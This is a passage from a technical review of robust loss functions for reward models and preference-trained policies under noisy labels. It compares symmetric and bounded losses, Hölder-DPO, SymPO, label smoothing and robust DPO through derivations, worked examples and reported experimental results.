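| Squared error on the probability | 1 | 0.25 | 0.086 | 0.0049 | 212 |
| Tanh-based | 1 | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 415 |
| Ramp | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | never |

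A loss may not need a weight that fades to zero to be robust. To speed up slow training, Wang and colleagues used a weight of exp(T·p(1 − p)), with T = 8. This gives an uncertain example about seven times the weight of a confidently wrong one, but the confidently wrong example always keeps some weight, and the loss has no upper bound. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 40% wrong labels, the network reproduced 6.5% of the wrong labels and 93.1% of the correct ones, and its test accuracy was 81.5%. All three results are better than those for mean absolute error, but they come only from images.

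### Redescending estimators

Statisticians had studied weights of this shape long before anyone trained reward models. Suppose someone measures a length ten times. Nine readings are close to 10, but the last is mistakenly recorded as 1,000. The mean is about 109, because each reading pulls on it in proportion to its distance. Peter Huber's estimator, from the 1960s, caps that pull, so the mistaken reading counts no more than a moderately distant one. In redescending estimators, the pull rises with distance at first, then falls back towards zero, so the reading of 1,000 has almost no influence.

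Losses on preference pairs correspond to these estimators. The squared loss on the margin behaves like the mean, since its weight grows without limit. Cross-entropy is closer to Huber's estimator, because its weight levels off at 1. The tanh-based loss, generalized cross-entropy, squared error on the probability and the ramp loss are all redescending, and the ramp loss's weight drops to exactly zero.

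In all the usual cases, a ceiling on the loss forces the weight towards zero as the margin falls. The weight is the downward slope of the loss, so the area under the weight curve to the left of zero equals the rise in the loss from a tie to its ceiling. That area is finite, so if the weight approaches a limit as the margin falls, that limit must be zero. An unbounded loss can also have a weight that falls to zero. An example is log(1 + ℓ), where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. Its weight falls to 0.14 at a margin of −6 and continues towards zero, but so slowly that the loss grows without limit.

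Redescending estimators have non-convex loss functions, which can have several local minima, so the result may depend on where the search begins. A reward model that starts training with large, mistaken margins could keep them under a tanh-based loss even if every label were right.

### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) applied the idea to preference training with Hölder-DPO, a loss for policies, in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. They present it as the first alignment loss with a provable redescending property and claim to prove that no existing method has this property.

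Their analysis uses the influence function, a standard tool of robust statistics. Let θ*(ε) be the parameters that minimise the expected loss when a share ε of the pairs is flipped. The influence function measures how fast θ* starts to move as ε rises from zero. At the minimum, the average gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

dθ*/dε at ε = 0 equals −H⁻¹ · E[∇θ ℓ(flipped pair)],

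where E is the average over flipped pairs and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss on clean data. The theorem assumes that H is positive definite, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the minimum. Since H does not depend on the flipped pairs, their influence comes entirely from their gradient, which is −w(Δ)·∇θ Δ. Fujisawa and colleagues call a loss redescending if this influence goes to zero as the flipped pair's margin goes to minus infinity. As long as ∇θ Δ stays bounded, a weight that fades to zero is enough.

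They found that ordinary DPO fails the test, as do four variants: IPO, which uses a squared error; conservative DPO and robust DPO, which allow for a known rate of label errors; and Dr. DPO, which guards against worst-case shifts in the data. For Hölder-DPO, they replaced the measure of fit behind cross-entropy with one from a family called Hölder divergences. This change multiplies the gradient of each flipped pair by p^γ, so the pair's weight becomes p^γ(1 − p), which goes to zero as p does. Generalized cross-entropy with q = γ gives the same weight.

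The loss that they actually trained with differs slightly. The divergence contains an integral over all possible data, which they replaced with an average over the training pairs. They list this coarse approximation among the method's limitations. Each pair then contributes

−(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ),

and differentiating gives a weight of γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)². At γ = 1, this is squared error on the probability, apart from a constant. At γ = 2, the value in their main experiments, the weight is 6p²(1 − p)², which is the same at Δ and −Δ. Hölder-DPO in its default form is therefore a symmetric loss like the tanh-based one, but with a sharper cut-off. Its weight is 0.375 at a tie, 0.012 at −3 and 0.00004 at −6, and an isolated pair would need about 13,800 units of time to climb from −6 to 0.

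The claim that no existing method is redescending is too broad, because the proof covers only the five losses tested. Under the same assumptions, the tanh-based loss is also redescending, since p(1 − p) goes to zero with p. So are the ramp loss and generalized cross-entropy. All three were already used in classification, and Nishimori and colleagues proposed the tanh-based and ramp losses for reward models and policies in the same month that Hölder-DPO appeared. Fujisawa and colleagues may still have been the first to prove the property for a preference-training loss.

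An earlier method came close. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, gave each pair in DPO a weight of

4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−Δ) · (1 + ασ(Δ)), with α at least 1,

which adds α times the tanh-based weight to the cross-entropy weight and rescales the sum to peak at 1. For α above 1, the weight falls on very wrong pairs, but only to 4α/(1 + α)². With α = 9, that floor is 0.36, so ROPO's loss is not redescending.

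In the experiments, Hölder-DPO outperformed the losses it was compared with. Fujisawa and colleagues trained two language models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, on a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 rated the 8-billion-parameter model's answers above the dataset's preferred answers in 63.1% of cases after training with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO and 58.0% with ordinary DPO. For the larger model, the corresponding figures were 64.7%, 62.0% and 60.2%.

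None of these comparisons included the tanh-based loss or generalized cross-entropy, so they do not show that Hölder-DPO improves on older bounded losses. One test of γ gives limited evidence about how the sharpness of the cut-off affects results. The model was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, again with 40% of the labels flipped, and a separate sentiment model scored its output. The average score rose from 0.898 at γ = 1, which amounts to squared error on the probability, to 0.942 at γ = 2, and peaked at 0.956 at γ = 6.

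The redescending property means that a pair's weight approaches zero as its margin becomes extreme, but many flipped labels have much smaller margins. If the true gap between two answers is one point, a flipped label has a margin of −1 under a perfect model. It keeps 79% of the maximum weight under the tanh-based loss and 62% under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2. Fujisawa and colleagues rule such cases out by assuming that flipped pairs have a probability close to zero under the true model. They also acknowledge that their method treats the majority's opinion as the truth and filters out minority opinions as noise, which they consider inappropriate where people legitimately disagree.

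Hölder-DPO also estimates the flip rate. If the trained model gave every pair a probability of either 0 or 1, the estimate would be the share of pairs at 0, whether their labels were wrong or the model had failed to learn them. With intermediate probabilities, the estimate depends on γ. In the film-review test, where the true flip rate was 40%, the estimate was 24% at γ = 2, 41% at γ = 6 and 44% at γ = 8. Fujisawa and colleagues used the default of γ = 2 to estimate that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. Another value of γ might have given a quite different figure.

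## What symmetric losses guarantee under label noise, and what they give up

A symmetric loss satisfies ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) = K at every margin Δ, where K is a constant (1 for the tanh-based loss). This property alone is enough for a guarantee against random label flips.

### Why random flips leave the best model unchanged

The risk of a reward model is its average loss over all the pairs it might meet. Let R be the risk under clean labels, and suppose that every label flips with the same probability ε, below one half. A flip turns Δ into −Δ, so the expected loss of a pair becomes

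(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ) = (1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + ε(K − ℓ(Δ)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(Δ) + εK.

Averaging over all pairs gives

noisy risk = (1 − 2ε)R + εK.

Flips bring the risks of different models closer together but never change their order. If two models have clean risks of 0.10 and 0.20 under the tanh-based loss, a flip rate of 30% changes these to 0.34 and 0.38. The best model under clean labels is therefore also the best under noisy ones, whatever the type of model, and finding it doesn't require knowing the flip rate. But the difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04, so telling the two models apart takes more labelled pairs.

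The result comes from research on classification. Manwani and Sastry proved in 2013 that symmetry is sufficient, according to *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015). That paper adds a converse, that only symmetric losses keep the order of all risks at every flip rate if models may also choose their scores at random. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry extended the theory to more than two classes in 2017.

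*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) gives a version for score differences, the form that reward models use. Suppose a developer has a pool of mostly good answers and a pool of mostly bad ones, and trains a model to score the first pool above the second. If the shares of good answers in the two pools are π and π′, the risk under a symmetric loss is (π − π′) times the risk with pure pools, plus a constant. With shares of 0.8 and 0.3, the factor is 0.5. Comparisons between two good answers or two bad ones add only to the constant. Under other losses, these comparisons add terms that depend on the model, so they can change which model has the lowest risk.

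These theorems describe the best model, but gradient descent may not find it. A nonnegative symmetric loss cannot be convex unless it is constant, so training can get stuck. The review *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that this difficulty sometimes leads to poor results.

### When cross-entropy also keeps the ranking

For cross-entropy, ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ, so the noisy risk is R plus ε times the average margin. Label flips therefore act like a penalty on large margins, and this penalty can change which model has the lowest risk.

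In one example, a reward model has two parameters, a and b, and is trained on four pairs that occur equally often. Under the correct labels, the first pair has margin 20a, the second a + 5b, and the last two a − b. With clean labels, cross-entropy training eventually ranks all four pairs correctly. With 20% of the labels flipped, it settles near a = 0.08 and b = 0.13, where the last two margins are −0.05, so half the pairs are ranked wrongly. Ranking those two correctly requires a to exceed b, but raising a also raises the first margin 20 times as fast, and the expected cross-entropy on the first pair increases once its margin passes log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, the value that matches an 80% majority. Under the tanh-based loss, the risk is lowest when all four margins are large and positive, with or without flips.

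Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, which Long and Servedio proved in 2010. A linear model can perfectly separate some datasets, yet if their labels are flipped at any non-zero rate, a linear model trained on them with cross-entropy does no better than random guessing. The same holds for every other convex loss that falls towards zero as the margin grows.

A loss that isn't symmetric can also protect against label noise. Under the squared loss on the margin, flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the loss-minimising scores by 1 − 2ε without changing their order, provided the model can shrink all its scores by the same factor. A reward model with a linear scoring layer can do this.

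Cross-entropy has no such problem if the model can set every margin independently and has unlimited data. If a share η of annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, flips change that share to

η̃ = (1 − 2ε)η + ε,

which is above one half exactly when η is. Cross-entropy's best gap, log(η̃/(1 − η̃)), is then too small but has the right sign, as in the earlier example with a 16% flip rate. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that every classification-calibrated loss keeps the right sign in this setting. A loss is classification-calibrated if minimising its expected value on a single case always gives the majority's answer. Any advantage of symmetric losses under uniform flips must therefore come from limited data or from limits on what the model can represent.

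One such limit applies to every reward model, however large, because each margin is a difference between two scores. Suppose answers A, B, C and D to a prompt have true scores of 6, 5, 0 and 2.5, and annotators nearly always compare A with C, D with C, or B with D. At a flip rate of 20%, cross-entropy puts A 1.38 above C. It also puts D 1.12 above C and B 1.12 above D, so B is 2.25 above C, and therefore above A. Even unlimited labels would not correct this error. It cannot occur if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, because cross-entropy then orders the answers by their share of wins, and flips preserve that order. It also cannot occur in a dataset with one pair per prompt if the model can score each prompt's answers independently.

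Cross-entropy needs more data to tolerate label noise when the preferences are less clearly separated. Im and Li analysed policies trained with cross-entropy, squared and hinge losses, none of which is symmetric. They modelled the inputs as two clusters of internal representations with opposite preferences. If the clusters are far enough apart, the policy ranks almost no new pairs wrongly up to a flip rate of one half minus a term proportional to √(log N/N), where N is the number of training pairs. The term is larger when each cluster is more spread out, so the policy then needs many more pairs to tolerate the same flip rate.

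Their analysis covers training that stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. At that stage cross-entropy is nearly symmetric. The sum of its values at Δ and −Δ is 1.39 when Δ is 0 and 1.45 when Δ is 0.5, but 6.0 when Δ is 6. Van Rooyen and colleagues also proved that under strong regularisation, which keeps the scores small, the solutions for cross-entropy and similar losses approach that of the unhinged loss, which is symmetric. A reward model with small margins after a single pass may therefore gain less from a symmetric loss than one trained until its margins are large.

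### Unequal flip rates

Nishimori and colleagues extended the theory to labels that flip at two different rates, ε₁ when the first answer in the pair is better and ε₂ when the second is. They proved that if a share π of pairs have the better answer first, this noise is equivalent to uniform flips at the average rate, πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂. The proof uses the fact that swapping the two answers and reversing the label leaves the margin unchanged. We can therefore imagine swapping each pair with probability one half, which makes the average flip rate the same for both positions.

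But swapping a pair after an annotator has labelled it cannot change whether the label is wrong. Suppose the better answer of a particular pair appears first with probability s. Its label is wrong with probability

ε_pair = sε₁ + (1 − s)ε₂,

and under a symmetric loss its expected loss is (1 − 2ε_pair)ℓ(Δ) + ε_pair K. If the order is random for every pair, s is always one half, every pair has the flip rate (ε₁ + ε₂)/2, and the theorem applies. If the order depends on the content, the flip rate differs between pairs, and the noisy risk gives some pairs more weight than others.

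Label noise can then reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the better answer always comes first in 40% of pairs, say those about programming, and second in the rest. Labels never flip in the first group and flip 40% of the time in the second. Model 1 confidently ranks only the programming pairs correctly, so its clean risk under the tanh-based loss is 0.6. Model 2 confidently ranks only the other pairs correctly, so its clean risk is 0.4. With the average flip rate of 24%, the lemma predicts noisy risks of 0.55 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2. The actual values are 0.36 and 0.64, so the worse model looks better.

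The lemma therefore needs the order of the answers to be independent of their content. It then covers annotators who tend to favour whichever answer they read first, but not Nishimori and colleagues' example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. Shuffling the order does not help, because this bias depends on the source of the answer. Every pair in which GPT-3.5 did better has a flip rate of 1, so its loss enters the noisy risk with a factor of −1 and training favours the wrong ranking. The example also violates their assumption that both flip rates are below one half.

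Bias does less damage if every pair's flip rate is below one half. All the factors 1 − 2ε_pair are then positive, and a model that ranks every pair correctly by a wide margin still has the lowest risk. If the model cannot do so, minimising the risk sacrifices accuracy on the pairs with the highest flip rates. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover errors that depend on the content of the answers.

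### From a correct ranking to a better policy

Nishimori and colleagues also studied policies trained with a rank-preserving reward model, meaning one that scores one answer above another whenever the true reward does. The best policy under the usual RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales. With a rank-preserving reward, this factor is larger for better answers, so probability moves from worse answers to better ones and the average true reward rises. The same argument applies to DPO-style training if the implicit reward is rank-preserving.

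The theorem guarantees an improvement over the reference model, but not by how much. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to three answers with true rewards of 10, 1 and 0, for an average of 3.7. With β = 1, the best policy for the true rewards scores almost 10. A reward model that scores the answers 10, 9.9 and 0 ranks them correctly, but the policy trained on it splits its probability almost evenly between the first two and scores only 5.7.

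Nishimori and colleagues claim that minimising any classification-calibrated loss preserves the ranking, assuming unlimited data and a positive chance of comparing every possible pair of answers. That claim is too broad, because the classification theorem behind it lets the model choose each margin independently. Cross-entropy is classification-calibrated, yet it ranked B above A in the example with four answers. The claim does hold for the tanh-based and ramp losses, because a reward model can minimise the expected loss on every pair at once by keeping the true order and spreading the scores far apart.

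### Experiments with digits and with policies

Nishimori and colleagues tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST image dataset. The true reward of an image was its digit, and a Bradley-Terry model generated the labels before any artificial flips. They trained a small convolutional network as the reward model on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes, then measured how often it scored the larger digit higher on 1,000 new pairs. The figures are averages over five runs.

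| Flip rate | Cross-entropy | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Tanh-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The tanh-based and ramp losses performed best, by a wide margin when labels were flipped and narrowly when they were not. Even the row without flips includes some contrary labels, because the Bradley-Terry model favours the smaller digit in about 8.6% of pairs if all digits are equally common.

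Recognising digits is easy for such a network, and with unlimited data cross-entropy would have kept the ranking. The steep decline under cross-entropy therefore probably reflects the small dataset and the 100 passes, which gave the network many chances to memorise wrong labels. Developers usually train reward models on language for a single pass, so the experiment may exaggerate the advantage of bounded losses for those models.

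Symmetry alone guarantees little, as the unhinged loss shows. Under this loss, an image's score rises without limit if the image wins more comparisons than it loses, and falls without limit otherwise. Nishimori and colleagues clipped the scores to between −20 and 20, so the loss is lowest when every digit from 5 to 9 scores 20 and every digit from 0 to 4 scores −20. Flipped labels do not change this solution, but it cannot rank the digits within either group. A model that scored digits this way and guessed on ties would be right on 77.8% of pairs, almost exactly the reported 77.7%.

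In their language experiments, Nishimori and colleagues trained policies without separate reward models. Their method, SymPO, replaces the cross-entropy loss in DPO with a symmetric loss. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one pass over 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the policy's answers to 1,024 test prompts were more helpful than reference answers. They also tested the loss from ROPO, which mixes cross-entropy with the tanh-based loss.

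| Policy loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (DPO) | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Tanh-based | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

At a flip rate of 40%, the tanh-based loss beat cross-entropy by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. About half of that advantage was present without added flips. Errors in the original labels could explain this, but so could the training settings, since all the methods used the same β and learning rate. The standard deviations, between 1 and 2 points, come from ten rounds of generating answers, so they don't include variation between training runs.

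Conservative DPO and robust DPO, which received the true flip rate, did no better than ordinary DPO. At 40% flips on UltraFeedback, they scored 54.4% and 55.2%. This comparison is hard to interpret because the printed formulas for both methods appear to contain mistakes. As printed, conservative DPO would reverse every label at a flip rate of zero, but it scored 84.3% on HH-RLHF without flips, which suggests that the mistake is only in the printed formula. The formula for robust DPO appears to have a wrong sign. That would make no difference at a flip rate of zero, so we can't tell from the results whether it affected training.

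The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), drops "robust" from the earlier title and claims only "competitive or higher performance" for SymPO compared with existing robust methods when noise is high.

### Scores that no longer measure preference strength

If a share η of annotators prefer A to B and the model puts A ahead by a gap g, the expected tanh-based loss is

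ησ(−g) + (1 − η)σ(g) = η + (1 − 2η)σ(g).

When η is above one half, the expected loss falls steadily as g grows, so no finite gap is best. This is true whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer A, whereas under cross-entropy the best gaps would be 0.04 and 4.6 respectively. When η is exactly one half, every gap gives the same expected loss.

In practice training stops early, and the gap grows more slowly when opinion is more evenly split. With the same updates as in the earlier escape-time calculation, a pair starting from a tie reaches a gap of 0.5 after 100 units of time if 51% prefer A, and 4.5 if 99% do. After 1,000 units the gaps are 2.7 and 6.9. A gap of 2.7 means the model gives A a 94% chance of winning, even though opinion is almost evenly split. The scores still carry some information about the strength of the preference, but they also depend on how long training lasted.

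All symmetric losses share this problem, because their expected loss on a pair is (2η − 1)ℓ(g) plus a constant, so the best gap is the same for every η above one half. Charoenphakdee and colleagues concluded that the preference probability cannot be recovered from the minimiser of such a loss. The same property makes these losses robust to flipped labels. A flip rate of 25% turns a 90% majority into a 70% majority, and the best gap is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish a real 90% majority from a real 70% one.

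This loss of information does no harm in best-of-N sampling, but it matters for PPO, as the example with scores of 10, 9.9 and 0 showed.

### Bounded losses that keep the magnitudes

A ceiling on the loss does not by itself destroy the magnitudes. For squared error on the probability, with p = σ(g), the expected loss is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p².

Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − η), so the minimum is at p = η. The loss is therefore proper, like cross-entropy, but it never exceeds 1. Charoenphakdee and colleagues list the closely related Savage loss among the losses from which the probability can be recovered.

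Generalized cross-entropy lies between cross-entropy and the symmetric losses. Setting its expected gradient to zero gives a best gap of log(η/(1 − η))/(1 − q), which is cross-entropy's best gap multiplied by 1/(1 − q). This factor is 3.3 at q = 0.7 and grows without limit as q approaches 1, where the loss becomes the tanh-based one. Hölder-DPO's training loss changes similarly, from proper at γ = 1 to symmetric at its default of γ = 2.

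| Loss | Bounded | Symmetric | Best gap, 75% prefer A | Best gap, 95% prefer A | Best gap, 95% prefer A, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | no | no | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Squared error on the probability | yes | no | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | yes | no | 3.7 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Ramp | yes | yes | any gap of 1 or more | any gap of 1 or more | any gap of 1 or more |
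| Tanh-based | yes | yes | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The last column shows the drawback of keeping the magnitudes. Squared error on the probability shrinks the gap under label flips exactly as cross-entropy does, because both losses match the probabilities in the noisy labels. Squared error can still help when data are limited, because it gives little weight to pairs the model confidently ranks the wrong way.

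Zhou, Wu and colleagues applied this loss to policies in *SquareχPO*. They started from χPO, a variant of DPO that penalises drift from the reference model more heavily, and replaced cross-entropy with squared error on the probability. They believe they were the first to use this loss for alignment, but they also cite earlier work that used the Savage loss, which in DPO amounts to the same loss with β doubled.

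Their analysis covers a broader kind of label error than uniform flips. With probability α, a label comes from an arbitrary distribution, which can differ from pair to pair. For n training pairs, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of a chosen comparison policy's by at most a constant times

√(log(|Π|/ζ)/n) + √α,

with probability at least 1 − ζ, where |Π| is the number of policies the method can choose from. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The constant is large, because it includes e^(2R_max), where R_max is the largest possible true reward. If R_max is 5, that factor alone is about 22,000, so the bound shows how the error scales but gives no useful estimate of its size. It also assumes that the best policy for a regularised version of the objective is among the candidates and that implicit reward differences have a fixed limit.

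Zhou and colleagues also treat flips at a known rate ε, which arise when a developer reverses some labels on purpose to protect annotators' privacy. They code the label as +1 or −1, multiply it by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.67 at a flip rate of 20%, and take the squared error against 2p − 1. This cancels the average effect of the flips, so the minimum returns to p = η and the score gap returns to its correct size. If flips are the only errors, the shortfall shrinks to zero as 1/√n. According to Zhou and colleagues, the earlier guarantee for robust DPO left a gap that did not vanish for general models. If other errors enter after the deliberate flips, the correction magnifies them, and the second term grows from √α to √(α/(1 − 2ε)).

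## Cross-entropy with a labelling error rate built in

Cross-entropy treats every label as a real judgement, but a developer can keep maximum likelihood and add slips to the model of the annotator. Suppose the annotator forms a preference as the Bradley-Terry model describes, and the recorded label then flips with probability ε, below one half. With p = σ(Δ), the probability of the recorded label is

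p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

because the label either matches the preference and did not flip, or contradicts it and did. The loss is −log p̃. However far the margin falls, p̃ stays above ε, so the loss never exceeds −log ε. Its gradient weight is

w(Δ) = (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)p),

which goes to zero with p.

Bayes' rule explains why the weight fades. Let c be the probability that the annotator really preferred the chosen answer, given both the model's scores and the recorded label. Then c = (1 − ε)p/p̃, which gives w = c − p. The weight is therefore the amount by which the label raises the probability that the annotator preferred the chosen answer. In the earlier example of annotators who mislabel one comparison in 100, c is only about 0.2 at a margin of −6, so the pair gets a weight of 0.19 instead of cross-entropy's 0.998.

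The log-odds of c are Δ + L, where L = log((1 − ε)/ε), so the weight equals σ(Δ + L) − σ(Δ). It peaks at Δ = −L/2 and falls symmetrically on either side. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy at ε = 0 and approaches a rescaled tanh-based loss as ε approaches one half.

This loss keeps the magnitudes of the scores, unlike the tanh-based loss. The expected loss is lowest when p̃ equals the share of recorded labels for the chosen answer. If ε is right, p then equals the true share of annotators who prefer that answer. A wrong ε distorts the scores. If the labels are clean but the developer assumes a flip rate of 5%, a 90% majority produces a score gap of 2.8 instead of 2.2, and for any majority of 95% or more, no finite gap minimises the expected loss.

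The idea predates language models. *Boosting in the presence of label noise* (2013) includes label-flip probabilities in the likelihood of logistic regression and estimates them together with the regression weights. The same method works for any classifier that outputs probabilities.

### A 10% chance of a random answer

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built an error rate into their reward model. Contractors compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, usually taking three to five seconds per comparison. The team assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people make errors at a constant rate that does not fall to zero even when one clip is far better than the other.

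A random answer is right half the time, so this assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The loss has a ceiling of −log 0.05 = 3.0, and its weight is 0.61 at a margin of −1, 0.44 at −3 and 0.04 at −6. An isolated pair takes 30 units of time to rise from a margin of −6 to 0, compared with 7 under cross-entropy and 415 under the tanh-based loss. A modest error rate therefore slows the updates on very wrong pairs considerably, while pairs that are wrong by a point or two keep most of the weight they have under cross-entropy.

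In the one-parameter example with 100 correct pairs and one mislabelled pair, θ now keeps growing and the model learns the correct pairs. But if the mislabelled pair's feature difference were 75 instead of 50, training from θ = 0 would stop near 0.012, with the model's predictions on the correct pairs barely above chance. With the tanh-based loss, θ would still keep growing, because that loss gives the most weight to tied pairs, whereas this one gives the most weight to a pair that is already somewhat wrong.

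Christiano and colleagues did not measure how much the assumption helped. They tested changes to six other parts of their method, using error-free synthetic labels that could have revealed little about a safeguard against human error. They also did not explain why they chose 10%, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out. That paper also mixes real and random answers in an appendix, but fits the rate by cross-validation.

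### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Two better-known corrections also use a flip rate, but neither shrinks the weight towards zero on pairs the model confidently ranks the wrong way. Label smoothing replaces each label with probabilities of 1 − ε for the chosen answer and ε for the rejected one. The loss becomes (1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ), where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and the weight is σ(−Δ) − ε. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies this loss to a policy.

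Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed an unbiased correction, called robust DPO (rDPO) when applied to a policy. Its loss is

((1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)) / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε),

and its weight is σ(−Δ) + ε/(1 − 2ε). The table compares the weights at ε = 0.05. The last column gives the best score gap when 95% of annotators prefer answer A and 5% of labels flip.

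| Loss | Weight at +6 | At 0 | At −3 | At −6 | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| Flip-probability likelihood | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Label smoothing | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.06 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 2.9 |

Label smoothing mainly restrains pairs that the model has already fitted. A pair's weight turns negative once its margin passes log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.94 here, so training pulls larger margins back. A confidently wrong pair loses only 0.05 of its weight. When labels are flipped, the flips and the smoothing both shrink the scores, so the best gap is even smaller than with cross-entropy.

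Chowdhury and colleagues showed that label smoothing minimises an upper bound on the flip-probability loss. The bound is loosest for the most extreme pairs. At a margin of −6, the flip-probability loss is 2.95 and the smoothed loss is 5.70, and the smoothed loss grows without limit as the margin falls further.

They rejected both losses because the expected value of each on noisy labels differs from that of cross-entropy on clean ones. This objection is weak for the flip-probability likelihood, because with the correct ε its minimum is still in the right place even though its expected value differs.

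### Unbiased on average, sensitive to one pair

With the right error rate, the unbiased correction gives the same gradient on noisy labels, on average, as cross-entropy gives on clean ones. Suppose a model correctly scores answer A 6 points above answer B, and 20 annotators compare the two, with one label flipped. Each of the 19 correct labels pushes the gap up with a weight of 0.058, for a total of 1.10, and the flipped label pushes it down with a weight of 1.05. The net upward push is 0.05, exactly what 20 clean labels would produce under cross-entropy.

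The cancellation requires 19 correct labels that affect the parameters in the same way as the flipped one. If a mislabelled pair has no such counterparts, nothing cancels its gradient, which is larger than under plain cross-entropy. In the one-parameter example with ε = 0.05, the unbiased correction settles at θ = 0.12, where the model assigns the correct pairs a probability of 0.53. Cross-entropy settles at 0.067 and label smoothing at 0.05.

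The corrected loss is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over all the ways the labels could have flipped. Training uses only one set of labels, though, and the correction makes the loss vary more from one set to another. For a pair with margin Δ, random flips give the loss a variance of ε(1 − ε)Δ²/(1 − 2ε)², so it varies most for pairs with the most extreme margins. Chowdhury and colleagues limit this variance by assuming that the network's outputs are bounded. The loss also has no minimum on an individual pair, since its weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε). A network flexible enough to fit every pair separately would keep widening all the margins, including those of mislabelled pairs.

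The paper acknowledges that updates on flipped pairs are "more aggressive in the wrong direction" than under DPO or label smoothing. Its defence is that flips are the minority, so the average update still points the right way. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, it proves that the expected reward falls short of the best policy's by an amount proportional to

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε),

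where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Matching the accuracy of DPO on clean labels thus takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or 25 times as many at a flip rate of 40%. The result assumes that the flip rate is known and that the starting policy's answers cover the features well. For neural networks in general, the bound does not shrink to zero.

The experiments include a rare test on reward models. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, then flipped 40% of the labels in a training set of 10,000 pairs. In one series they trained a reward model and then used PPO to optimise the policy, and in the other they trained the policy directly. The table gives the mean true reward of the reviews after 1,000 steps of training the reward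 model in the first series and the policy in the second.

| Method | Clean labels, cross-entropy | 40% flips, cross-entropy | 40% flips, label smoothing | 40% flips, unbiased correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| DPO-style policy | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Label smoothing helped the reward model but hurt the policy, so results on one do not always carry over to the other. The unbiased correction's strong results are compatible with its sensitivity to outliers. All the pairs concern one simple quality, so updates from different pairs probably cancel well, and 1,000 steps of 16 pairs make only 1.6 passes over the data. At ε = 0.4 the weight is σ(−Δ) + 2, which varies only between 2 and 3, so the correction nearly turned cross-entropy into the unhinged loss, whose weight is constant.

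On HH-RLHF, where the true flip rate is unknown, they tried four values of ε for the unbiased correction and chose 0.1 because it worked best. With Llama-2-7B, the correction improved the policy's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51.2% over the starting model's, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing. They ran label smoothing with the ε chosen for the unbiased correction, so its result is hard to interpret. Neither experiment included the flip-probability likelihood itself.

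### A flip probability for each pair

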